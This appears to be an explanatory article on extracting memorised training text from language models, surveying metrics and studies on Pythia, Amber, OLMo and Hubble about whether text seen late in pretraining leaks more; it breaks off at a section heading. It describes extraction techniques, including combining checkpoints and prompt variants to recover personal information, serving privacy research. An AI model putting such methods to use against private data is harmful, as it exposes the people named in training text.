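# Training-data extraction from pretrained language models: why data seen late in pretraining can be more exposed

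## How text is memorised in pretraining and extracted afterwards

Training-data extraction means recovering training text from a trained language model. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far, and does not store its training documents as files. Yet when given the opening words of a training document, it will sometimes produce the rest word for word. The recovered text may be a software licence that appears on thousands of web pages, but it may also be a private person's telephone number or a chapter of a novel still in copyright. Privacy researchers study the problem for this reason, and litigants have begun to cite their papers in court.

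It is well known that text repeated in the training data leaks more often than text that appears once, and that large models leak more than small ones. It is less clear whether it matters when in training the model sees a text. Several experiments find that a passage seen once near the end of training is easier to recover than a similar passage seen once near the start, while others find no difference. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the effect of data order among the field's open questions. Judging between these experiments requires some knowledge of how a training run proceeds and what an extraction test measures.

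### A training run from first batch to last

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. OLMo 2 7B, a model of about seven billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the model, its data and its training code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the training run.

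Text must be cut into fixed-length sequences before training. For the institute's earlier model, described in *OLMo* (2024), the developers joined all documents end to end with a marker after each, cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and shuffled the sequences. A sequence can therefore begin in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another. The shuffled order is the same in every run, and anyone can work out from the published files which text was in which batch. Research on the order of training data depends on such records, which few commercial developers release.

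For OLMo 2 7B a batch consists of 1,024 stretches of 4,096 tokens each, about 4.2 million tokens in all. The model predicts every token in a stretch from the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a token predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum, and a token given a probability of one half adds 0.69. The optimiser, the rule for changing the weights, then computes which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss and moves them all a little, which completes one step. Many optimisers also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and gradually removes the effect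 of old updates.

At this batch size, pretraining on the 3.9 trillion tokens takes about 930,000 steps. Each appearance of a text in a batch is one exposure. The exposure's training position is the step at which it occurs, or the fraction of the run completed by then. A fifty-token passage that occurs only once contributes to one of the 930,000 updates, along with some four million other tokens. It is not obvious that this would leave a trace in the model, but nothing in the training objective discourages memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ideal solution to the training task would be to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set.

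The size of each weight update depends on the learning rate, which developers change during training according to a learning-rate schedule. For OLMo 2 7B, the rate rose from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, then fell along a cosine curve. The developers designed the curve to reach a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens, but they stopped this stage at 3.9 trillion, when the rate was still about a fifth of the peak. In the next stage, called the cooldown or annealing, they lowered the rate linearly to zero over another 50 billion tokens, or about 12,000 steps.

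Walsh and colleagues treat the cooldown as a separate stage, which they call mid-training. They ran it on a different mixture of text, with the best-rated web pages, more academic and encyclopaedic writing, and synthetic mathematics problems. They ran it three times from the same starting point, with the data in a different random order each time, and averaged the resulting weights to produce the released model. The institute's next generation follows much the same pattern. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports batches of 4.2 million tokens for the 7B model, a modified cosine learning-rate schedule in pretraining, and a linear decay in mid-training. A smaller run in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses a simpler schedule, in which the learning rate stays roughly constant after the warm-up until step 90,000 and then drops to zero over the last 10,000 steps.

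Fewer updates follow text seen late in pretraining, which leaves less time for forgetting, the loss of a text's memorised advantage as training continues on other data. This should make late text easier to recover. But the learning rate has fallen by then, so the update on the late text itself is smaller, which should make it harder to recover. Text in the cooldown also comes from a different selection of sources. Experiments are needed to determine the direction and size of any net effect.

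Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Walsh and colleagues released thousands of them. A researcher who knows the order of the batches can find the step at which the model trained on a passage, then use checkpoints to measure the loss on that passage before the step, shortly after it, and at the end of training.

OLMo 2 7B is a transformer with a stack of 32 blocks. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, which starts as a representation of the token there. Each block adds to this list in two stages. First, each of the block's 32 attention heads computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token and copies over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, expanding the 4,096 numbers to 11,008, transforming them,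 and compressing them back to 4,096. After the last block, the model converts the list at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

To continue a passage correctly, the model must move information from the opening words to the position where it predicts the next one. Only attention moves information between positions, so we would expect it to take part in verbatim recall. This does not imply that attention contributes to the difference between text seen early and text seen late in pretraining.

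### From blind search to the prefix test

Before 2020, many researchers assumed that large language models leaked very little of their training data. The usual sign of memorisation is overfitting, a much lower loss on training data than on new data, and large language models showed little of it. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, had a training loss only about 10% below its loss on unseen text. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues tested the assumption on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights.

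The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens. A third were generated without a prompt, a third without a prompt but with extra randomness in the first tokens, and a third as continuations of five to ten tokens of web text. High probability alone was a poor guide to which samples were memorised, since GPT-2 also gives high probability to repetitive text. It was more useful to compare GPT-2's predictions with a second measure, such as how well an ordinary file-compression program shrinks the text. A text that GPT-2 predicts easily but the program compresses poorly may be memorised. The researchers used six such rankings to pick 1,800 candidates, searched the web for each one by hand, and had OpenAI check them against the original training data.

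They confirmed 604 distinct memorised texts, at least one in a thousand of the samples generated. Nobody inspected the other 598,200 samples, so the true number must be higher, probably much higher. Most of the memorised texts were harmless, such as news headlines, licences and log files. But 46 contained the names of individuals in text other than news, 32 contained contact details, and some were long random identifiers that occurred in only one training document, though often several times within it. Looking for overfitting would not have revealed this memorisation, because the average loss on the training text was close to normal even though a few passages had abnormally low loss.

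Memorised text can be extracted from commercial models as well as research models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered passages of copyrighted books from all four commercial models they tested, though in very different amounts.

A blind search can show that leaks exist, but it cannot measure how often a particular kind of text leaks, so it is of little use for comparing text seen early in training with text seen late. Most later studies start from text known to be in the training data. In the standard procedure, the tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and has it generate 50 more. The passage counts as extracted if these exactly match the remaining 50 tokens of the original (the suffix). Because the tester must already have the text, the procedure is more an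 audit than an attack. It also misses text that the model would reproduce only under a different prompt.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, applied this test at scale to GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. An exact match of fifty tokens is a demanding criterion, because fifty tokens of the Pile average about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence. The researchers deliberately over-sampled passages with many copies in the Pile, so their percentages are far higher than a random sample would give, and the trends matter more than the percentages themselves.

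Larger models, more repetition and longer prefixes each raised the share of passages that could be extracted. The share rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both model size and the number of copies. A tenfold increase in model size raised it by 19 percentage points, and it went from low for passages with a handful of copies to high for those with hundreds. The GPT-2 study had already found the effect of repetition on a small scale in a list of web links. The largest model reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more, and the smallest reproduced none without extra help. With 50 tokens of prefix, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the test passages correctly, and with 450 tokens it completed 65%.

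Prefix length has the same effect in newer models. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens on three instruction-tuned models, including a version of OLMo 2 7B, and found that longer prefixes made the correct suffix more probable in all three. They then put an unrelated or a related document before the prefix. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable, but passages near the extraction threshold often crossed it in either direction. A change in the number of extracted passages can therefore come entirely from borderline cases.

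Any study of training position has to account for these regularities. Model size and prefix length are easy to hold fixed. Repetition is harder to control because the more often a passage is repeated, the later its last exposure tends to come. If a passage has nine exposures scattered at random through the run, the last falls on average 90% of the way through, whereas a single exposure falls on average at the midpoint. An experiment that sorts passages by last exposure without matching the number of copies will therefore show late text to be easier to extract, even if position itself has no effect.

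### How probable is the passage?

The prefix test does not specify how the model should generate its 50 tokens. Researchers mostly use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step. The same prefix then always produces the same output, so one attempt is enough. Greedy extraction succeeds if the correct token ranks first at all 50 steps, however small its lead over the second most probable token.

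In ordinary use a model more often draws the next token at random in accordance with the probabilities, and then the margins matter a great deal. The chance that the whole suffix comes out is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ that of the second given the prefix and the first suffix token, and so on. Nobody has to generate anything to find P, since one pass of the model over the complete passage yields all 50 factors. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed to measure extraction in this way. The probability that a suffix fails to appear in n independent samples is (1 − P)ⁿ. To see it at least once with probability q, one therefore needs

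n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − P)

samples. A few invented cases show how steep the relation is. Suppose that the model gives every token of a 50-token suffix the same probability, and that someone wants a 95% chance of seeing the suffix.

| Probability of each token | Loss per token | Probability of the whole suffix | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.077 | 38 |
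| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.000014 | about 210,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | about 370 billion |

Greedy decoding reproduces the passage exactly in every row, because a token with more than half of the probability always ranks first. All five passages therefore appear equally exposed in a greedy test, although sampling would produce the first within minutes and effectively never produce the last.

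The suffix's probability P equals e raised to the power of −50 times the per-token loss, so small differences in loss become large ratios in probability. When the probability per token falls from 0.98 to 0.90, the loss rises by only 0.085, but the suffix becomes about 70 times less likely. Suppose the model partly forgets a passage, so that its probability per token falls from 0.98 just after exposure to 0.90 by the end of the run. A study of loss would find a slight increase and a study of greedy extraction would find no change, yet the number of samples needed would have risen from 7 to 580.

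Token probabilities in real passages are less even than in these examples. Most tokens are nearly certain, but a few are not, and one unlikely token can make the product very small. Such a token can also make greedy decoding fail even when random sampling would produce the passage fairly often. Hayes and colleagues show such a case from the largest model of Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. The correct token ranked first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the output diverged from there. Under random sampling, each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact suffix. By the formula above, 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

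Such cases are common enough to change the totals. On 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3%, and an unlimited number of samples would extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy figures can also overstate what a casual user is likely to encounter. With Pythia 2.8B, it takes more than 17 samples per email before the number of emails with at least an even chance of appearing matches the greedy count.

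Even the ranking of models can depend on the measure. Pythia 1B leaked more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under the probabilistic measure at every number of samples that Hayes and colleagues tried. The ranking of two checkpoints of one model, or of early and late batches in one training run, could reverse in the same way. A null or small positive result from greedy extraction is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

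The minimum P at which a passage counts as extractable is a matter of convention. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use 0.001, or one appearance in a thousand samples. This is stricter than it may sound, because a 50-token passage must have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.87 per token to reach it. At most nine of the 50 tokens can differ from the model's first choice, since any token that isn't the first choice has a probability of at most 0.5 and ten such tokens would bring the product below 0.001.

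Their main concern is that the tests described so far also undercount memorisation by demanding an exact match, so a copy with one altered comma fails. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the language model Llama 1 13B produced the exact suffix with probability 0.143 and a trivially different version with probability 0.148. The second was the greedy continuation, so a greedy test for exact matches would have missed this passage. Near-verbatim extraction accepts any output within a fixed number of edits of the original, in this study five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. The original *Gatsby* suffix and its close variants together had a probability of at least 0.716.

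The obstacle is the number of variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens out of 50, and no one can score them all. Cooper and colleagues instead keep track of the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and add up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the original. This gives a lower bound at roughly the cost of 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages of Wikipedia, it matters a good deal which definition one picks:

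| What counts as extraction | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact match | 0.61% |
| Probabilistic, exact match | 1.42% |
| Greedy, up to five edits | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic, up to five edits | 2.57% |

The model and the passages are the same in all four rows. Rates from different studies are comparable only where the definitions agree, which is one reason experiments on training position are hard to compare.

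### When a match is only a good guess

A model can also produce a training text without having memorised it. For example, it can continue "one, two, three, four" by following the pattern. In an extreme case, the prompt contains the whole passage and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, tried this with the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B. The model exactly repeated 70.1% of the passages from its training data, which alone would look like massive leakage, but it also repeated 70.6% of passages it had never seen.

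The problem is milder with ordinary prefixes, but it remains. In the GPT-Neo study of 2022, Carlini and colleagues gave the same test passages to GPT-2, whose training data did not include the Pile. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Larger GPT-2 models did not do appreciably better, which supports the conclusion that larger GPT-Neo models completed more passages because they had memorised more, not merely because they guessed better.

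A training text counts as memorised when the model gives it a higher probability than its general predictability explains. To apply this definition one has to know how predictable the text would have been to the same model without the exposure. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues estimate it from matched controls, texts that the model never saw but that resemble the tested text in source, format and length. Each text receives a score by the same procedure, for example its suffix probability P. If there are N controls, the p-value for a tested text s is

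p-value(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If none of 5,000 controls reaches the score of s, the p-value is 1/5,001, or 0.0002. If 499 of them reach it, the p-value is 0.1, and the score is not unusual. If s were an unseen text of the same sort as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so a place near the very top suggests that the model has seen it. A researcher who fixes a cut-off of, say, 1% in advance has at most a 1% chance of wrongly declaring an unseen text memorised.

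The test used 5,000 Wikipedia passages dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in OLMo 2 32B's training data, and 5,000 control passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2024, after the cut-off. Every passage had a 50-token prefix. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate calibrated on the controls was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent extraction rate can therefore be explained without memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control passage, which inspection showed had been in the training data.

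The longer suffix thus gives a lower match rate but better evidence of memorisation. The contrast is sharper when the test uses suffix probabilities instead of greedy matches. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and after subtracting that rate, 2.64% of the training passages counted as memorised on the 50-token test and 1.06% on the 10-token test, the reverse of the order in the raw figures. Studies that count short matches without controls measure an unknown mixture of memorisation and competence.

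The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the texts. Articles from 2024 may differ from older ones in subject or style, and some will quote older text. A text that misses the threshold may also be memorised in a way that this prefix and score do not reveal, so the test can support a claim of memorisation but cannot refute one. Comparing early and late training passages with each other cancels out predictability only if the two groups are equally predictable to begin with. That assumption is risky when the late text comes from a hand-picked cooldown mixture, so each group then needs its own controls.

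For a single book there is no population from which to draw thousands of controls. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore paired books from the training data of Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, with later books by the same writers. They paired *The Hunger Games*, for example, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published in 2025. They moved a window of 100 tokens across both books and computed the probability of the window's second half given its first. They then removed quotations from older works, since *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest remaining probability in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. This threshold has no certified error rate.

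For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probability thresholds for counting a 50-token passage as memorised lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even the higher figure corresponds to an average probability of only 0.38 per token. Unseen prose by the same author never exceeded that average over 50 tokens, so a passage can be identified as memorised even if it is far too improbable ever to appear in a sample. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data.

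Most of what the model had memorised would never appear in its output. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the suffix at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ samples. Generating them at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call memorised text "extractable" only if a realistic number of attempts will produce it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the extractable part of *The Da Vinci Code* shrinks from 68.5% to 12.3%. Forgetting can therefore make a passage impractical to extract even while its probability remains many orders of magnitude above that of comparable prose the model has never seen.

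## Pythia and OLMo: does a text's place in the training order matter?

The easiest way to look for an effect of training position, which requires no new training, is to test many training passages on an open model with a published data order and see whether it reproduces late ones more often. Several teams have tried this or something close to it. They disagree about whether position matters, and they give developers conflicting advice on where to put sensitive text. Most of the disagreement is explained by which texts each team tested and whether the team knew when those texts appeared in training.

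### The Poisson test on Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) presents sixteen models built partly to study questions of this kind. They range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Half trained on the Pile and half on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Within each half, every model trained on the same batches in the same order, and the developers released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of a run of about 143,000 steps.

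The researchers expected the model to memorise late text more. They thought a transformer first adds new information to its internal representation and then gradually integrates it with the rest, so late text would have had less time to be integrated. To test this, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if greedy decoding reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then divided the sequences into groups of 512, in training order, and counted the memorised ones in each group.

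If position makes no difference, every sequence has the same small chance of being memorised, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Here P(k) is the share of groups that contain exactly k memorised sequences, and λ is the average number per group. The researchers checked the fit with a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the observed counts and compares each with the count expected at the same rank under a Poisson distribution. For the 12-billion-parameter model the fit was very good, with and without deduplication. They concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation, and that a developer cannot protect a text by moving it to the beginning or the end. They still recommended putting sensitive text at the beginning, because developers could then detect its memorisation in a partly trained checkpoint, before the run was over.

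This test sorts the counts, which discards their order. If the roughly 286,000 groups were rearranged so that most of the memorised sequences came at the end of the run, the plot would look the same. A trend can show up only as a spread of counts slightly wider than in a Poisson distribution. If the model memorised 1% of sequences on average, with the rate rising steadily from 0.8% at the start of the run to 1.2% at the end, the average group would contain about five memorised sequences. The trend would raise the standard deviation of the counts from 2.26 to 2.34, which would be hard to see on a plot. Yet a direct count would clearly show the trend, with about 120,000 memorised sequences in the first tenth of the run and about 173,000 in the last. Biderman and colleagues give no such count in the body of their paper.

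The criterion for memorisation could also hide an effect of position. Position should matter most for text that the model sees only once, but a single exposure rarely leads to an exact match of 32 tokens. Most sequences that pass the test are probably repeated or formulaic. Suppose a software licence opens 1,000 sequences scattered across the run, and the model can recite it only because it saw the last few copies recently. All 1,000 sequences give the same prompt, so they all count as memorised, even the earliest. Memorised copies of repeated text would therefore appear evenly spread over the run even if only recency mattered.

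Deduplication solves only part of this problem. The developers removed documents that closely resembled another document as a whole, so two web pages that share only a licence would both remain. The deduplicated dataset also has 207 billion tokens, while the training run used 300 billion. Training reached the end of the dataset after about 69% of the run and started again, so nearly half of the texts appeared twice and have no single position in the training order.

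A short-lived effect would be even harder to find. If the rate of memorisation were constant until the last 1% of the run and then doubled, the total would rise by only 1%. More broadly, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), a more recent study of Pythia, questions whether a strict 32-token match is a robust definition of verbatim memorisation.

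### A graded score on Amber

A less strict measure produced a different result. *LLM360* (2023) describes the training of Amber, an English-language model with seven billion weights. Its developers divided the training data into 360 chunks and saved a checkpoint after each. They sampled 1,000 sequences from every chunk, again with a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation. They recorded whether the whole continuation was right and also the share of its tokens that matched. A model that gets 20 of the 32 tokens right scores 0.63 on this second measure and 0 on the Pythia test.

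The developers computed this score at ten checkpoints and grouped the chunks by when the model had seen them. At these checkpoints, Amber had memorised the most recent data much better than older data. The score for a given chunk fell a little as training continued on later data, then slowly rose again. The later rise may simply reflect general improvement, since a model that predicts all text better will also guess more tokens of old training text correctly.

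Unlike the Poisson test, this design compares early and late data directly and follows the same chunk both when it is recent and when it is old, so a peculiarity of one chunk can't explain the pattern. The developers also scored chunks that a checkpoint had not yet been trained on, which gives some idea of how much of the score comes from the text being predictable anyway.

The evidence also has weaknesses. The developers show the difference in a plot but do not quantify it. They did not save the optimiser's state, the running averages it uses to scale each update, so these were reset whenever training resumed from a checkpoint. Four chunks made training break down, so the developers skipped them and repeated the first four chunks at the end of the run. Because the model saw that text both early and late, the intermediate checkpoints are better evidence than the final one.

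Amber differs from Pythia in too many ways to attribute their different results to the scoring method alone. The original Pythia study's lead author also no longer supports its result. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe it as an initial null result and say that later studies with better methods confirmed the hypothesis that late data is more likely to be memorised. They add that apparent memorisation after a single exposure is often just the model reconstructing templated text, which is a reason for caution about every exact-match study in this section.

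### OLMo at 112 checkpoints

Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, followed a fixed set of texts through training and recorded at which checkpoints the model could reproduce them, without examining when the model had seen each one. They mainly studied the first OLMo 7B, which was trained on a collection called Dolma. They took the first 64 tokens of up to 500 documents from each of Dolma's 2,418 files and removed duplicates within this sample, which left 1,205,572 sequences. They then ran the usual 32-token test at 112 checkpoints, spaced 5,000 steps apart.

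The final checkpoint reproduced 26,423 of the sequences, or 2.19%. In total, 44,559 came out correctly at one or more checkpoints, and 1,127 at every checkpoint after the untrained one. Leybzon and Kervadec counted how many of the final 26,423 sequences each earlier checkpoint could already reproduce. This count rose by an average of 666 per checkpoint in the first fifth of the run and by 87 per checkpoint after that. At the last checkpoint it jumped by 4,177.

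Average gains in the later part of the run were small because, at each checkpoint, the model began reproducing many sequences and stopped reproducing nearly as many. Most sequences in the final set had alternated between spells of success and failure, commonly 15 to 20 in total. More than half of the unbroken spells that lasted to the end of training had begun in the last tenth of the run. For one passage of marketing copy, the model produced the correct text at one checkpoint and quite different marketing copy at the next, and it kept switching for most of the run.

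Leybzon and Kervadec concluded from the overall curve that models memorise at the highest rate early in training and at the very end, and at the lowest rate in between. They tentatively advised developers to put sensitive data in the middle, but acknowledged that only an experiment with sensitive data placed at different points could confirm the advice.

### Where the final jump comes from

The jump at the last checkpoint comes from how the researchers chose the texts, as they point out. They selected only sequences that the model reproduces correctly at that checkpoint. Some of these are borderline cases that the model happened to get right there, and it fails on a share of them at the checkpoint before. The count must therefore peak at whichever checkpoint the researchers use for the selection.

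Leybzon and Kervadec confirmed this by repeating the analysis with a checkpoint three-quarters of the way through training, which reproduced 24,687 sequences. The spike moved there, and the count dropped again straight afterwards:

| At the previous checkpoint | Still reproduced at the next | Lost at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Already reproduced | 17,740 | 2,225 |
| Not reproduced | 2,409 | 2,313 |

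The model had gained 4,722 of these sequences since the previous checkpoint and lost 4,538 by the next one. Nothing unusual happened in training at that point. Earlier checkpoints had already reproduced all but 129 of the gained sequences, so very few can be texts that the model had just learned for the first time.

The totals support the same conclusion. The number of reproduced sequences grew from 24,687 three-quarters of the way through training to 26,423 at the end, an increase of 1,736 over about 28 checkpoints, or about 62 per checkpoint. A real gain of 4,177 in the last 5,000 steps would require the total to have fallen by more than 2,400 first.

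In an independent example, *Train Once, Answer All* selected 1,000 sequences that one checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had memorised, then tested them at other checkpoints. The share the model reproduced correctly was highest at step 90,000, the checkpoint used to select the sequences.

The cycles of forgetting and relearning need similar caution. Leybzon and Kervadec were puzzled that a model could relearn a text it had apparently lost, given how rarely texts in their sample were repeated. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the weights can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the output can then diverge. The text can look completely forgotten even though the probability of the original passage has barely changed. Some texts may really have been forgotten and relearned, but exact matches cannot distinguish these cases from small movements around a threshold.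 Leybzon and Kervadec also tried looser definitions, based on how many characters of the output differed from the original, and got curves of much the same shape. These definitions still compare greedy outputs, so they have the same weakness.

### Texts reproduced before their turn

The steep rise early in the run looks like more promising evidence that training position matters. Checkpoints from the first 6% of training had already reproduced half of the final set at least once, which might suggest that the model memorises early text especially well.

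That conclusion would require knowing which texts came early in training, and Leybzon and Kervadec did not match the sequences to the steps at which the model was trained on them. They reported that they could not find OLMo's data order, although it can be reconstructed from the released files. Their curve therefore shows when the model became able to reproduce a text, but not when it was trained on that text.

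By a rough calculation, the difference is large. According to *OLMo*, the developers sampled 2 trillion tokens from Dolma and trained the 7B model on 2.46 trillion, so it began a second pass over the data in a new order. After 6% of the run, it had processed about 150 billion tokens, or 7% of the sample. Because the developers shuffled the sequences, the model should have reached about 7% of the final set by then, or some 2,000 texts, but it had already reproduced more than 13,000. It must therefore have reproduced around 11,000 texts, over two-fifths of the final set, before it reached the copy that the researchers had sampled.

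A model can do this either because it has seen another copy of the text or because it can predict the text from general patterns. Leybzon and Kervadec tried to limit the first possibility by removing duplicates, and were reassured that this removed only 0.2% of the sample. But they searched for duplicates only within the sample, which contains roughly one in 3,000 of the documents in the training data. Even if every document in the data had ten copies, a random sample of this size would rarely contain two copies of the same document, and removing duplicates would shrink it by only one or two sequences in a thousand. The low figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often the tested texts occur in the full dataset.

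The second possibility also matters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact occurrence of the 1,000 memorised sequences from the training data and trained a new model of the same size from scratch. It still completed 74.4% of them word for word, including software licences and the standard text of genealogy websites, where only the surname changes from page to page. Near-copies of such texts remained in the data, so the experiment does not show whether the model relied on those or on ordinary prediction. It does show that a model can pass the test without having seen the exact text, and matched controls would have revealed this in the OLMo study too.

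The same explanation fits another of Leybzon and Kervadec's findings. After 5,000 steps, when the model had seen about 1% of the data, it reproduced 3,096 of the sequences. The final checkpoint still reproduced 94% of them, and every checkpoint in the last 80% of the run reproduced the same set of nearly half. Leybzon and Kervadec suggest that text memorised early becomes "crystallized" in the model. But widely repeated boilerplate would show the same pattern, because the model would learn it early from its many copies and retain it as more copies arrived.

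The advice to use the middle of the run is thus based on a curve that is steep at both ends. The steep start is largely due to texts that the model could reproduce before reaching them in training, and the steep end is due to selection. Neither effect is relevant to a private letter that occurs once in the data. The Amber result suggests that putting such a letter in the middle might be safer than putting it at the end, but none of these results favours the middle over the beginning.

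Leybzon and Kervadec repeated their study with Pythia 6.9B and found the same trends, but weaker. They had the data order for this model, and they sampled over a million sequences from 100 equal segments of the run. They used the segments only to make the sample representative, and then analysed it by checkpoint as before. They did not compare the segments with each other, which would have tested the effect of training position.

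### More checkpoints, more extracted text

An attacker can exploit the fact that a text may be extractable at one checkpoint but not another, whatever the cause. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains this way. It counted a passage as extracted if any of several attempts succeeded, using different checkpoints, model sizes or versions of the prompt. Its standard test used Pythia 6.9B at step 140,000, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix from the middle of a training sequence.

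Small changes to the prompt, such as shortening it or putting random characters in front, increased the total text extracted by over 20%, even though most such changes made an individual attempt less likely to succeed. Combining checkpoints raised the yield to about 1.5 times that of a single checkpoint. Combining two kinds of variation, such as checkpoints and prompts, raised it to two to three times that of the standard test, and using all three kinds raised it somewhat further.

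Most of the extractable passages could be extracted from all nine Pythia checkpoints in the comparison, but a substantial number could be extracted from only a few, or from just one. Releasing many checkpoints therefore gives an attacker more chances to extract these less consistent passages. In a test with 2,000 items of personal information from the Pile, the best single model produced the correct item for 22.2% of them, and a combination of checkpoints did so for 33.1%. Some of this gain may be luck, because extra attempts give a model more chances to guess a predictable address or name, and More and colleagues do not report how often the same number of attempts would succeed on information that the models had never seen.

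They also tested models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Deduplication lowered the extraction rate, but an attacker who combined several attempts still recovered considerably more than one who made a single attempt. Relearning, as well as forgetting, contributed to the differences between these models' checkpoints. The first pass through the deduplicated data ended at about step 99,000, and the comparison used checkpoints from step 100,000 onwards, so the models must have seen some of the tested passages for the second time between one checkpoint and the next.

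None of this is evidence about data seen late in training. More and colleagues drew all 100,000 test passages from the first 100,000 steps, so that every checkpoint they compared would already have seen them. This suited their purpose but excluded the last 30% of the run. They did extract more of these passages from later checkpoints than from earlier ones. That increase doesn't show an advantage for late text, because the passages were the same at every checkpoint and later checkpoints had seen them longer ago. Forgetting alone would have lowered the yield, so further copies of the passages, or a general improvement in prediction, must have more than offset it.

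### Chance as an experimenter

Observational studies of this kind could in principle provide evidence about cause. Developers shuffle the training sequences, so whether a text comes early or late is random, like the assignment of patients to groups in a clinical trial. Early and late texts should therefore be equally predictable on average, apart from any effect of position, and a consistent difference between them in the finished model would be such an effect. This reasoning does not apply to a cooldown on specially selected text, because developers choose which texts come late.

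To use this natural experiment, a researcher must know the step of every exposure and compare texts with the same number of copies. The comparison should use one fixed checkpoint and a graded measure such as the loss or the suffix probability. The Amber study comes closest, but it did not match texts by number of copies. The Pythia study had the right data order but used an unsuitable test. The other two studies did not compare texts by position in the training order.

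Even a perfect study of this kind could not identify the mechanism. In a single run, fewer updates follow late text than early text, the learning rate is usually lower when the model trains on it, and the model is more capable by then. These differences depend on the step number in the same way for every text, so more data from that run cannot separate them. Texts that occur exactly once are the best test of position, but so few of them become extractable that a study would need a very large sample to compare early with late. A researcher who inserts chosen texts into the training data can control the number of copies and put the same texts at different positions in different runs.

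## Hubble: the same texts inserted early or late

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment of this kind. They trained the Hubble family of language models, released in October 2025, on web text with inserted passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They controlled how often each inserted text appeared and, for six of the models, when it appeared. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the finished model had memorised more of them than a model trained on them throughout the run.

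### The inserted texts

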